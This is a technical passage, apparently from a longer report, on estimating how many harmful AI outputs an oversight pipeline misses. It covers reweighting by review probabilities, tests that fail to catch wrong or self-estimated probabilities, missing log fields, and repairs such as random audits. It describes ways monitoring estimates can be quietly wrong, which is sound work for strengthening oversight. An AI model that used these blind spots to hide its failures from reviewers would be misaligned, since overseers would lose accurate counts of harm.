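A total can also look right when its parts are wrong. Suppose the reviewing tool can't open very long outputs and replaces each one with a shorter flagged output to keep the queue full. Half of the selected outputs that score above 0.9 are too long, and all the replacements score between 0.7 and 0.8. The log records a probability of 0.2 for every flagged output. If the reviewed outputs in each score band fail at the same rate as the band as a whole, the results are as follows.

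| Score | Expected reviews | Actual reviews | Gap in standard deviations | Estimated failures | True failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 800 | 1,100 | +11.9 | 1,375 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 600 | 300 | −13.7 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| All flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 4,975 | 6,000 |

All three tests give exactly the expected result for the flagged outputs as a whole, but the estimate is about 1,000 failures too low. Testing each score band separately reveals the fault. Pooling two detector versions could hide an error in the same way. If each version flagged half of the outputs, and their true review probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1, the overall review rate would still be 0.2.

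London and Joachims give a similar case with three actions. The recorded propensities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the true ones are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. For a uniform policy, the average weight is (0.5 + 1.5 + 1)/3 = 1, even though two of the recorded propensities are wrong. They therefore suggest also testing each action on its own, with a policy that always picks it. Their main concern is filters that run after the recommender chooses, such as a rule against playing explicit songs to children. Songs that the filter sometimes removes will have an average weight below 1, and the other songs will have an average weight above 1.

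In simulated logs with ten actions and 100,000 records, the tests almost always detected the problem when the least likely action was unavailable in at least a tenth of the records. Testing each action separately was more sensitive but also raised more false alarms.

An oversight team that tests by stage, detector version and score band will have the same difficulty. With 50 groups and a threshold of p < 0.05, it would get two or three false alarms a day. At Microsoft's threshold of 0.0005, it would get about one every 40 days. Small groups also make faults harder to detect. A group of 100 flagged outputs should have 20 reviews, with a standard deviation of 4, so the count would have to be off by about 14 to trigger an alarm at Microsoft's threshold. Combining several days of data for such groups would be better than loosening the threshold.

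### Probabilities estimated from the same log

None of these tests is informative if the analyst estimated the probabilities by counting how often each action occurred. In *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, Jeunen and London (2023) prove that the average weight is then 1 for any policy, even if there is an unobserved confounder, meaning a factor missing from the log that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

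The example has two items and two kinds of user. One item earns an average reward of 1 from its fans and 0 from everyone else, while the other earns an average of 0.7 from each group. The system can identify the fans and usually shows each user the item that suits them, but the log doesn't record which users are fans.

The paper varies the share of fans and how often the system shows the less suitable item. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 visits are by fans, and the system shows the less suitable item 10% of the time.

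| | Niche item | General item |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to fans | 3,600 | 400 |
| Shown to others | 600 | 5,400 |
| Total showings | 4,200 | 5,800 |
| Total reward | 3,600 | 4,060 |
| Estimated propensity | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Estimated reward if shown to everyone | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| True reward if shown to everyone | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The analyst would wrongly conclude that the niche item is better, although it would earn little more than half as much as the general one. The niche item's true propensity was 0.9 for fans, so the correct calculation is 3,600/0.9 = 4,000, which gives an average of 0.40.

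The tests can't detect the mistake. The 0.42 was calculated from the actual number of niche showings, so the expected number, 10,000 × 0.42 = 4,200, must match it. The weights add up to 4,200/0.42 = 10,000, and the harmonic mean is exactly 2. With these numbers, the estimate ranks the two items correctly only if the system shows the less suitable item more than about 22% of the time. At 50%, the choice no longer depends on who the fans are, which removes the bias.

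The same thing could happen if reviewers chose 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged outputs by instinct. Suppose they are good at spotting failures, and 1,800 of the outputs they choose are failures. An analyst who divides 2,000 by 10,000 gets a "probability" of 0.2 and an estimate of 9,000 flagged failures, when there are really 6,000. The count test would show no gap. Testing by score band might expose the error if the reviewers favoured high scores, but not if they relied on something the log doesn't contain.

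A gap of exactly zero is suspicious. With independent draws at 0.2, the number of reviews would equal 2,000 on only about one day in a hundred. If the count matches exactly every day, either the software draws a fixed number of outputs or someone calculated the probabilities from the counts.

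## What is lost when a field is missing or wrong

Many logs contain no selection probabilities. How much an analyst can still learn from them depends on their other fields. We can see this by removing fields from the million-output example one at a time.

### Removing fields one at a time

An analyst who lacks only the probabilities can recover them by dividing the number of outputs reviewed in each group by the group's size. Experts read 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged outputs and 990 of the 990,000 unflagged ones, so the review rates were 0.2 and 0.001. With these rates, the estimate is again 9,000 failures. This works because every output in a group had the same chance of review.

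If the flags are also missing, the analyst has only 2,990 labels. Of these, 1,203 are failures, so the failure rate appears to be 40%, about 45 times the estimated 0.9%. An analyst who distrusts the 40% and assumes nothing about the selection can say only that there were between 1,203 and 998,213 failures, because experts found 1,787 outputs harmless and every unread output could be a failure.

Losing the flags matters less if the log still has the probabilities. The estimated total is still 9,000, but the analyst can no longer estimate the detector's precision and recall directly. In this example the analyst could even work out the flags from the probabilities, since only flagged outputs had a probability of 0.2. That wouldn't be possible if the review probability rose gradually with the score.

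A team that stores only the reviewed outputs loses the group counts. If it also lacks the selection probabilities, it still knows the detector's precision (60% of flagged outputs were failures). But it doesn't know what share of outputs the detector flagged, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.3%, the rate among unflagged outputs, to 60%. If the operator kept the texts and the detector, it can estimate that share by running the detector on a random 100,000 of the texts. About 1,000 would be flagged, which gives the share to within about 3%.

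The date of a rate change is easy to overlook. On two example days, experts read 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged outputs and found 1,200 failures.

| | Flagged outputs | Review rate | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day A | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Day B, morning | 5,000 | 0.3 | 1,500 | 1,050 | 3,500 |
| Day B, afternoon | 5,000 | 0.1 | 500 | 150 | 1,500 |
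| Day B, total | 10,000 | | 2,000 | 1,200 | 5,000 |

If the log has neither the time of each decision nor the version of the selection rule, the two days look identical, and an analyst would estimate 6,000 failures for both. That estimate could also be too low. If experts had found 750 failures in the morning of day B and 450 in the afternoon, the correct estimate would be 2,500 + 4,500 = 7,000. Overestimates seem more likely in practice, because operators tend to raise the review rate when failures are common. The error is easy to fix if each record has a time and the team kept a history of its configuration changes.

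When a field is missing from only a few records, dropping those records adds another stage of selection. If one of the three missed failures has no recorded probability, dropping it lowers the estimate from 9,000 to 8,000. It's better to fill in 0.001 from the rule in force at the time and mark the value as filled in.

### Five errors in MSN's logs

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much such errors matter in real data, using one day's logs from the MSN homepage. They used 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing, and introduced one error at a time into the training records. They trained a new policy on the faulty records, then estimated its performance twice, once from those records and once from the untouched test records. With correct data, the two estimates always agreed to within 5%.

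| Error in the training records | Gap between the two estimates |
|---|---|
| An extra feature marked the article that the service had chosen | 8.7 times |
| Overrides replaced 10% of the actions, making the recorded probabilities wrong | 3.0 times |
| Readers' demographic data was missing | 2.4 times |
| Clicks on the top two articles arrived before the others | 1.3 times |
| Default values replaced the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 times |

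Agarwal and colleagues had encountered at least four of these errors in practice. The gap for early clicks rose to 1.7 when the learning algorithm kept the influence of new records constant instead of gradually reducing it.

We can see why the extra feature does so much damage. A policy that knows which article the service chose can choose the same one every time, so it matches every record. For a given reader, the weighted estimate then averages

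Σₐ p(a) · r̄(a)/p(a) = Σₐ r̄(a)

which is the sum of all the articles' click rates. With ten articles that each draw clicks from 5% of readers, the estimate would be 50%. When the policy has to make a real choice, the feature isn't available, and the click rate would be 5%.

A similar calculation shows how a few overrides can distort an estimate. Suppose a page has ten candidate articles, one of them an earthquake report, and editors replace a random tenth of the service's choices with that report. Each replaced record keeps the probability p of the article that the service had picked, so it gets a weight of 1/p. Each of the ten articles contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the average weight of these records, so a replaced record counts as ten on average. For a policy that always shows the earthquake report, the average weight across all records should be 1 but is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, so the estimated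 click rate is nearly double the true one. With 21 candidates, it would be triple.

In a review pipeline, the effect of an override depends on which probability the record keeps. If a manager adds an unflagged output by hand, filling in 0.001, the probability of review, does the same damage as with user reports. If the record keeps 0.999, the probability of the "no review" decision, a failure counts as only about one failure.

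The MSN figures come from a single day on one site, so the same errors could have different effects elsewhere. They also come from policies that the learning algorithm chose for their high estimated performance, and this kind of selection tends to favor policies whose estimates are inflated by errors. The same problem can arise when an oversight team picks the best of fifty thresholds or detectors, though not when it estimates a total number of failures. After picking one, the team should estimate its performance again on records that weren't used to choose it.

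### Estimating the missing probabilities

Counting reviews within groups is the simplest way to estimate probabilities from a log. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (Atan, Zame and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a medical example where such counts are useful. It compares two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes the stones through a small puncture. The last row below adds the weighted rates.

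| Success rate | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |
| All patients, weighted | 83% | 78% |

Open surgery did better for both sizes of stone but worse overall, because it was used for most of the large stones, which are harder to treat. Nobody recorded the probability that a patient would get each treatment, but we can estimate it for each stone size. Of the 357 patients with small stones, 87 had open surgery, so each of those 87 counts as 357/87, or about 4.1 patients. Of the 343 with large stones, 263 had open surgery, so each counts as 343/263, or about 1.3. With these weights, open surgery has about 583 successes out of 700, or 83%.

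Averaging the success rates for small and large stones, weighted by how common each size is, gives the same result. Hirano, Imbens and Ridder, in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, prove that the two methods are identical when the recorded facts about each case fall into discrete categories. The correction fails if doctors also considered something the table omits, such as the patient's general health.

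#### Why an estimate can beat the true probability

In the published version of the paper, from 2003, Hirano and colleagues show that weighting by a flexible estimate of the probability, instead of the true probability, gives an efficient estimate of a treatment's average effect. "Efficient" means that no other well-behaved method has a lower variance in large samples.

The formula in their *Addendum to Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2002) helps to explain this. Let T be 1 if an expert reviewed an output and 0 otherwise, Y its label, p its true review probability, and m the failure rate among outputs with the same recorded facts. With the true probability, each output contributes TY/p to the total. With an estimated one, in large samples it contributes

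TY/p − (m/p)(T − p) = m + T(Y − m)/p

The right-hand side starts from the group's failure rate and uses the reviews only to correct it. It has the same form as design-based supervised learning, with m in place of the machine label. The random draw now affects only the difference Y − m, which is usually smaller than Y when failures are common.

In the million-output example, dividing by the fraction reviewed produced this gain for flagged outputs. For unflagged outputs, m is only 0.003, so their contribution to the variance falls only from 2,997,000 to about 2,988,000. The standard error of the total falls from 1,738 to 1,731. This result therefore gives almost no benefit to an overseer whose uncertainty comes mostly from missed failures.

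*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) reports a similar advantage in reinforcement learning, where a policy makes a series of decisions. Estimating the probabilities from the same data used to evaluate the new policy often gave a lower error than using the true probabilities. It also gave a lower error than estimating them from a separate data set, because only the same data can correct for chance variation in the sample. If experts happened to read 1,960 of 10,000 flagged outputs today instead of the expected 2,000, using today's rate of 0.196 corrects for the shortfall, but using last month's rate of 0.2 doesn't.

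Recording probabilities is still worthwhile. An analyst who has the true values can always calculate the estimated ones too, but can't recover the true values from the estimates. The true values also allow checks that estimates from the same log would pass automatically.

#### Conditions for a good estimate

Hirano and colleagues assume unconfoundedness. This assumption holds when selection is a random draw that depends only on the flag and the log includes the flag, but not when reviewers choose by instinct. Atan and colleagues note that critics object to this assumption, and to the requirement that every action have some chance of being chosen, because the observed data can't show whether either holds. Unlike a doctor studying old records, an operator can make both conditions true by design.

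*Estimation of Causal Effects Using Propensity Score Weighting* emphasises that the estimate also has to be flexible enough to match the real selection rule. In the million-output example, the review probability jumps from 0.001 to 0.2 at a score of 0.7. A smooth curve fitted to the scores would blur that jump. If the curve gave outputs just below the threshold a probability of 0.01, each failure found there would count as 100 instead of 1,000.

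Too much flexibility causes a different error. If an analyst divides the 990,000 unflagged outputs into 10,000 groups of 99, about nine in ten groups contain no reviewed output. In most of the others, experts read one of the 99 outputs, so a failure there counts as 99. The three missed failures would then add only about 300 to the total instead of 3,000.

*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for a series of decisions. Estimating each probability from a longer history of events lowers variance in large samples but increases bias in small ones. With only 990 reviews of unflagged outputs, an oversight team should use a few broad groups, chosen to match the selection rule.

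The smallest probabilities are the hardest to estimate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning*, write the bias from using an estimate β̂ instead of the true probability β* as

bias = E[r · (β*/β̂ − 1)]

where r is the reward and the average is over the new policy's choices. For a review log, this means that each failure counts as β*/β̂ failures on average. If the true probability is 0.001, an estimate of 0.0005 turns the 3,000 missed failures into 6,000, while an estimate of 0.0015 turns them into 2,000. The errors in the probability are the same size, but the underestimate does three times as much damage.

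Zhang and colleagues also found that the items that appeared least often in a recommendation log had the lowest and most uncertain estimated probabilities. The same would be true of rare kinds of output. Experts would read about five of 5,000 unflagged outputs in one language, so the estimated review rate for that language would have a relative error of about 45%.

Estimated probabilities sometimes do less harm. In the same paper's three synthetic data sets, recommenders trained with estimated probabilities and capped weights were at most 1.2 percentage points less precise in their top five recommendations than those trained with the true probabilities. The paper's method reduces the influence of records whose weights are large and uncertain. That may help a company train a recommender, but an overseer who used it would reduce the influence of the missed failures.

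#### Logs without any random draw

Strehl, Langford, Li and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, address the harder case where the old system made no random choices. They rely on the system having changed over time. If it showed an article to a certain kind of reader on three days out of ten, they assign the article a probability of 0.3 for that kind of reader. They estimate these probabilities from the log and raise any that fall below a minimum, which limits the weights but causes the same kind of undercounting as clipping.

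A review team that didn't record selection probabilities could estimate them if its threshold has changed. For example, experts might read every output that scores above a threshold, set at 0.5 on five days and 0.7 on five others. An output scoring 0.6 would be reviewed only on the five days with the lower threshold, so its estimated probability of review over the ten days is 0.5. If about 20 failures a day score between 0.5 and 0.7, experts find about 100 of them on those five days. Dividing by 0.5 gives about 200, the correct total for all ten days.

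The method works only if the threshold changes are unrelated to the outcomes. If the operator lowered the threshold because of a wave of misuse, there might be 30 such failures a day while it was low and 10 a day while it was high. Experts would find 150, and the method would estimate 300 failures when there were actually 200. Outputs that scored below 0.5 had no chance of review on any day, so the method can't estimate how many of them failed.

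### Outputs that had no chance of review

If experts read only flagged outputs in the million-output example, the number of missed failures could be anywhere from 0 to 990,000. The range narrows if we assume that the failure rate never rises as the score falls. About 25% of the outputs that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 were failures, so at most 25% of the unflagged outputs would be failures, or 247,500. The detector's recall could still be anywhere from 2.4% to 100%. The assumption could also be wrong, since a detector may give very low scores to a kind of failure absent from its training data.

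Reading more outputs narrows the range much faster. If experts find no failures in 300 random unflagged outputs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate among unflagged outputs is about 1%. That means at most 9,900 missed failures and a recall of at least 38%.

A new random sample is the best repair for most missing fields, because experts can label stored texts at any time. Suppose the log has lost everything except the texts and the 2,990 labels. The operator draws another 2,990 outputs at random from the remaining 997,010 and has experts read them. They would find about 23 of the 7,797 undiscovered failures. Each of these counts as about 333 failures in the new estimate, while the 1,203 known failures count as one each because their labels are already certain. The estimated total would average 9,000, with a standard error of about 1,610, which is slightly better than the original estimate's,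 but the repair requires as many reviews as the first round.

Ranges are more useful when most of the relevant outputs had a chance of review. Suppose a new detector also flags 10,000 outputs, including 8,000 that the old one flagged. Experts had read 1,600 of those 8,000 and found 1,120 failures, for an estimate of 5,600. If they never read unflagged outputs, any number of the other 2,000 could be failures, so the new detector catches between 5,600 and 7,600. The old one caught 6,000, so either could be better. Reading a random 200 of the 2,000 would probably settle which is better. If 120 of those 200 are failures, the new detector catches about 5,600 + 1,200 = 6,800.

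### Ad ranking without recorded probabilities

The October 2026 paper by Malmir and colleagues at Meta tests what companies can do when they have no recorded probabilities and can't easily reconstruct them. The researchers took five candidate policies for ranking ads and the existing policy, each of which had served a separate share of live traffic, so they knew its true click rate. They tried to identify the best candidate using the existing policy's log.

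To replace the missing probabilities, they trained a classifier to predict which policy produced each pairing of user and ad. If the classifier gives a logged pairing a probability of 0.6 for the candidate and 0.2 for the existing policy, that record gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, which estimates how many times as often the candidate would produce such a pairing as the existing policy would. The table shows the results over 50 random subsamples of the data.

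| Method | Picked the best candidate | Average error in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by estimated ratios | 24% | 4.1% |
| Click model | 36% | 14.1% |
| Click model, trained with weights | 40% | 11.6% |
| Click model plus weighted correction | 38% | 1.9% |
| Weighted click model plus weighted correction | 44% | 2.0% |

Picking at random would have been right 20% of the time, so weighting alone was hardly better than guessing. Doubly robust estimation, which starts with the click model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them, did best.

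Weighting had a much lower average error than the click models but was worse at picking the winner, probably because its errors were uneven. They were about 1.9% for two candidates and about 7% for the other three, so they could easily change the order. A click model that is 12% too low for every candidate would still rank them correctly.

The candidates were also very close. The weighted click model put its winner only 0.15% ahead of the runner-up on average, with a 95% interval from −0.31% to 0.60%, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues conclude that these candidates should be tested live. All 50 subsamples came from the same five candidates, so the percentages could be quite different for another set. In simulations with larger differences between policies, weighting alone picked the best policy at least 60% of the time, and the doubly robust method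 did so at least 90% of the time.

#### Deciding when to run a live test

Malmir and colleagues also derive a limit on the click model's error with three parts: the model's error on impressions that the old system often produced, a sampling error, and the share of the candidate's impressions that the old system rarely or never produced. More data can shrink the first two but not the third. With enough data, picking the candidate with the highest estimate loses at most about twice the largest such share among the candidates, in clicks per impression. If that is more than the company is willing to lose, the rule is to test the candidates live.

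The rule is very cautious because it allows for the model being completely wrong about every unfamiliar impression. In the production test, picking the wrong candidate lost an average of 0.002 to 0.008 clicks per impression, depending on the method. To guarantee a loss below 0.008, the unfamiliar share would have to be under 0.4%. In the simulations, that share averaged 12% even when the policies were most alike, so a company that followed the rule strictly would run a live test almost every time.

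The unfamiliar share is itself an estimate, and missing fields can make it look too small. A common measure of overlap between policies is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each record. Dividing it by the number of records gives 1 when all the weights are equal, which normally means that the policies overlap well. In one simulation, Malmir and colleagues hid all the ad features from the classifier. The measure rose from 0.59 to a perfect 1.00, because the classifier could no longer tell the policies apart. Weighting alone then picked the best policy only 27% of the time, compared with 62% before.

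The million-output example has the same problem. With the correct weights of 5 and 1,000, the effective sample size is about 1,010, or 34% of the 2,990 reviewed outputs. An analyst without the flags would give every reviewed output a weight of 334. The effective sample size would rise to 2,990, but the estimate would be about 402,000 failures instead of 9,000.

#### When a probability isn't well defined

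Malmir and colleagues object that an ad's probability may not be well defined, which is a harder problem than a missing record. The ranking model always picks the ad with the highest score, so given every input, the ad that appeared had a probability of 1. Given only some of the inputs, the probability depends on which ones we leave out, and the system makes no random draw that would settle which choice is right.

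This applies to an oversight pipeline if outputs reach experts only by competing for places, or if staff remove some outputs without recording why. It also applies to the effects of blocking when several filters and retries determine what a user sees. It doesn't apply just because the detector is complicated. If the last step before review is a random draw with a known probability, we can treat everything before it as fixed.

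A separate random audit gives a sound estimate even if the main queue has no usable probabilities. Suppose the queue takes the 2,000 highest-scoring outputs and finds 1,900 failures, and the operator adds an audit that selects each output with probability 0.001, independently of the queue. Each of the queue's 1,900 failures counts as one. The other 998,000 outputs contain 7,100 failures, of which the audit finds about seven, and each of those counts as 1,000. The estimated total is about 8,900, close to the true 9,000. The operator has to record which outputs the queue took, but doesn't need to know why it took them.

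### Repairs for each field

| Missing or wrong field | What the log can no longer show | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion probability | Failure rate and recall | Count reviews in groups that had equal chances, or draw a new random sample |
| Flag | Precision and recall | Rerun the saved detector, or infer the flag from the probability |
| Count of all outputs | Failure rate, if the probabilities are also missing | Add up 1/p, or run the detector on a sample of stored texts |
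| Time and rule version | Which review rate applied | Use the history of configuration changes, if the times survive |
| Score or threshold | Results at other thresholds | Rerun the detector, but don't use the new scores as selection probabilities |
| Detector version | Whether a change came from the detector or the model | Match decision times to the release history, if only one version ran at a time |
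| Detector's input | How a new detector would score the same case | None, unless another system kept a copy |
| Random draw | Whether each decision followed the rule | Recompute it from the output's ID and the key, or compare totals |
| Unit of the draw | The standard error | Group the records by conversation or batch |
| Choice before an override | Which outputs chance selected | Recompute the draw, or give a range |
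| Label status | Whether an unlabelled output is harmless or unread | Review a random sample of the unlabelled outputs |
| Reviewer and rubric version | Whether the model or the standard changed | Relabel a random sample from each period with one rubric |
| Probability that the log kept the record | Totals and rates | Compare the log with a separate count for each kind of record |
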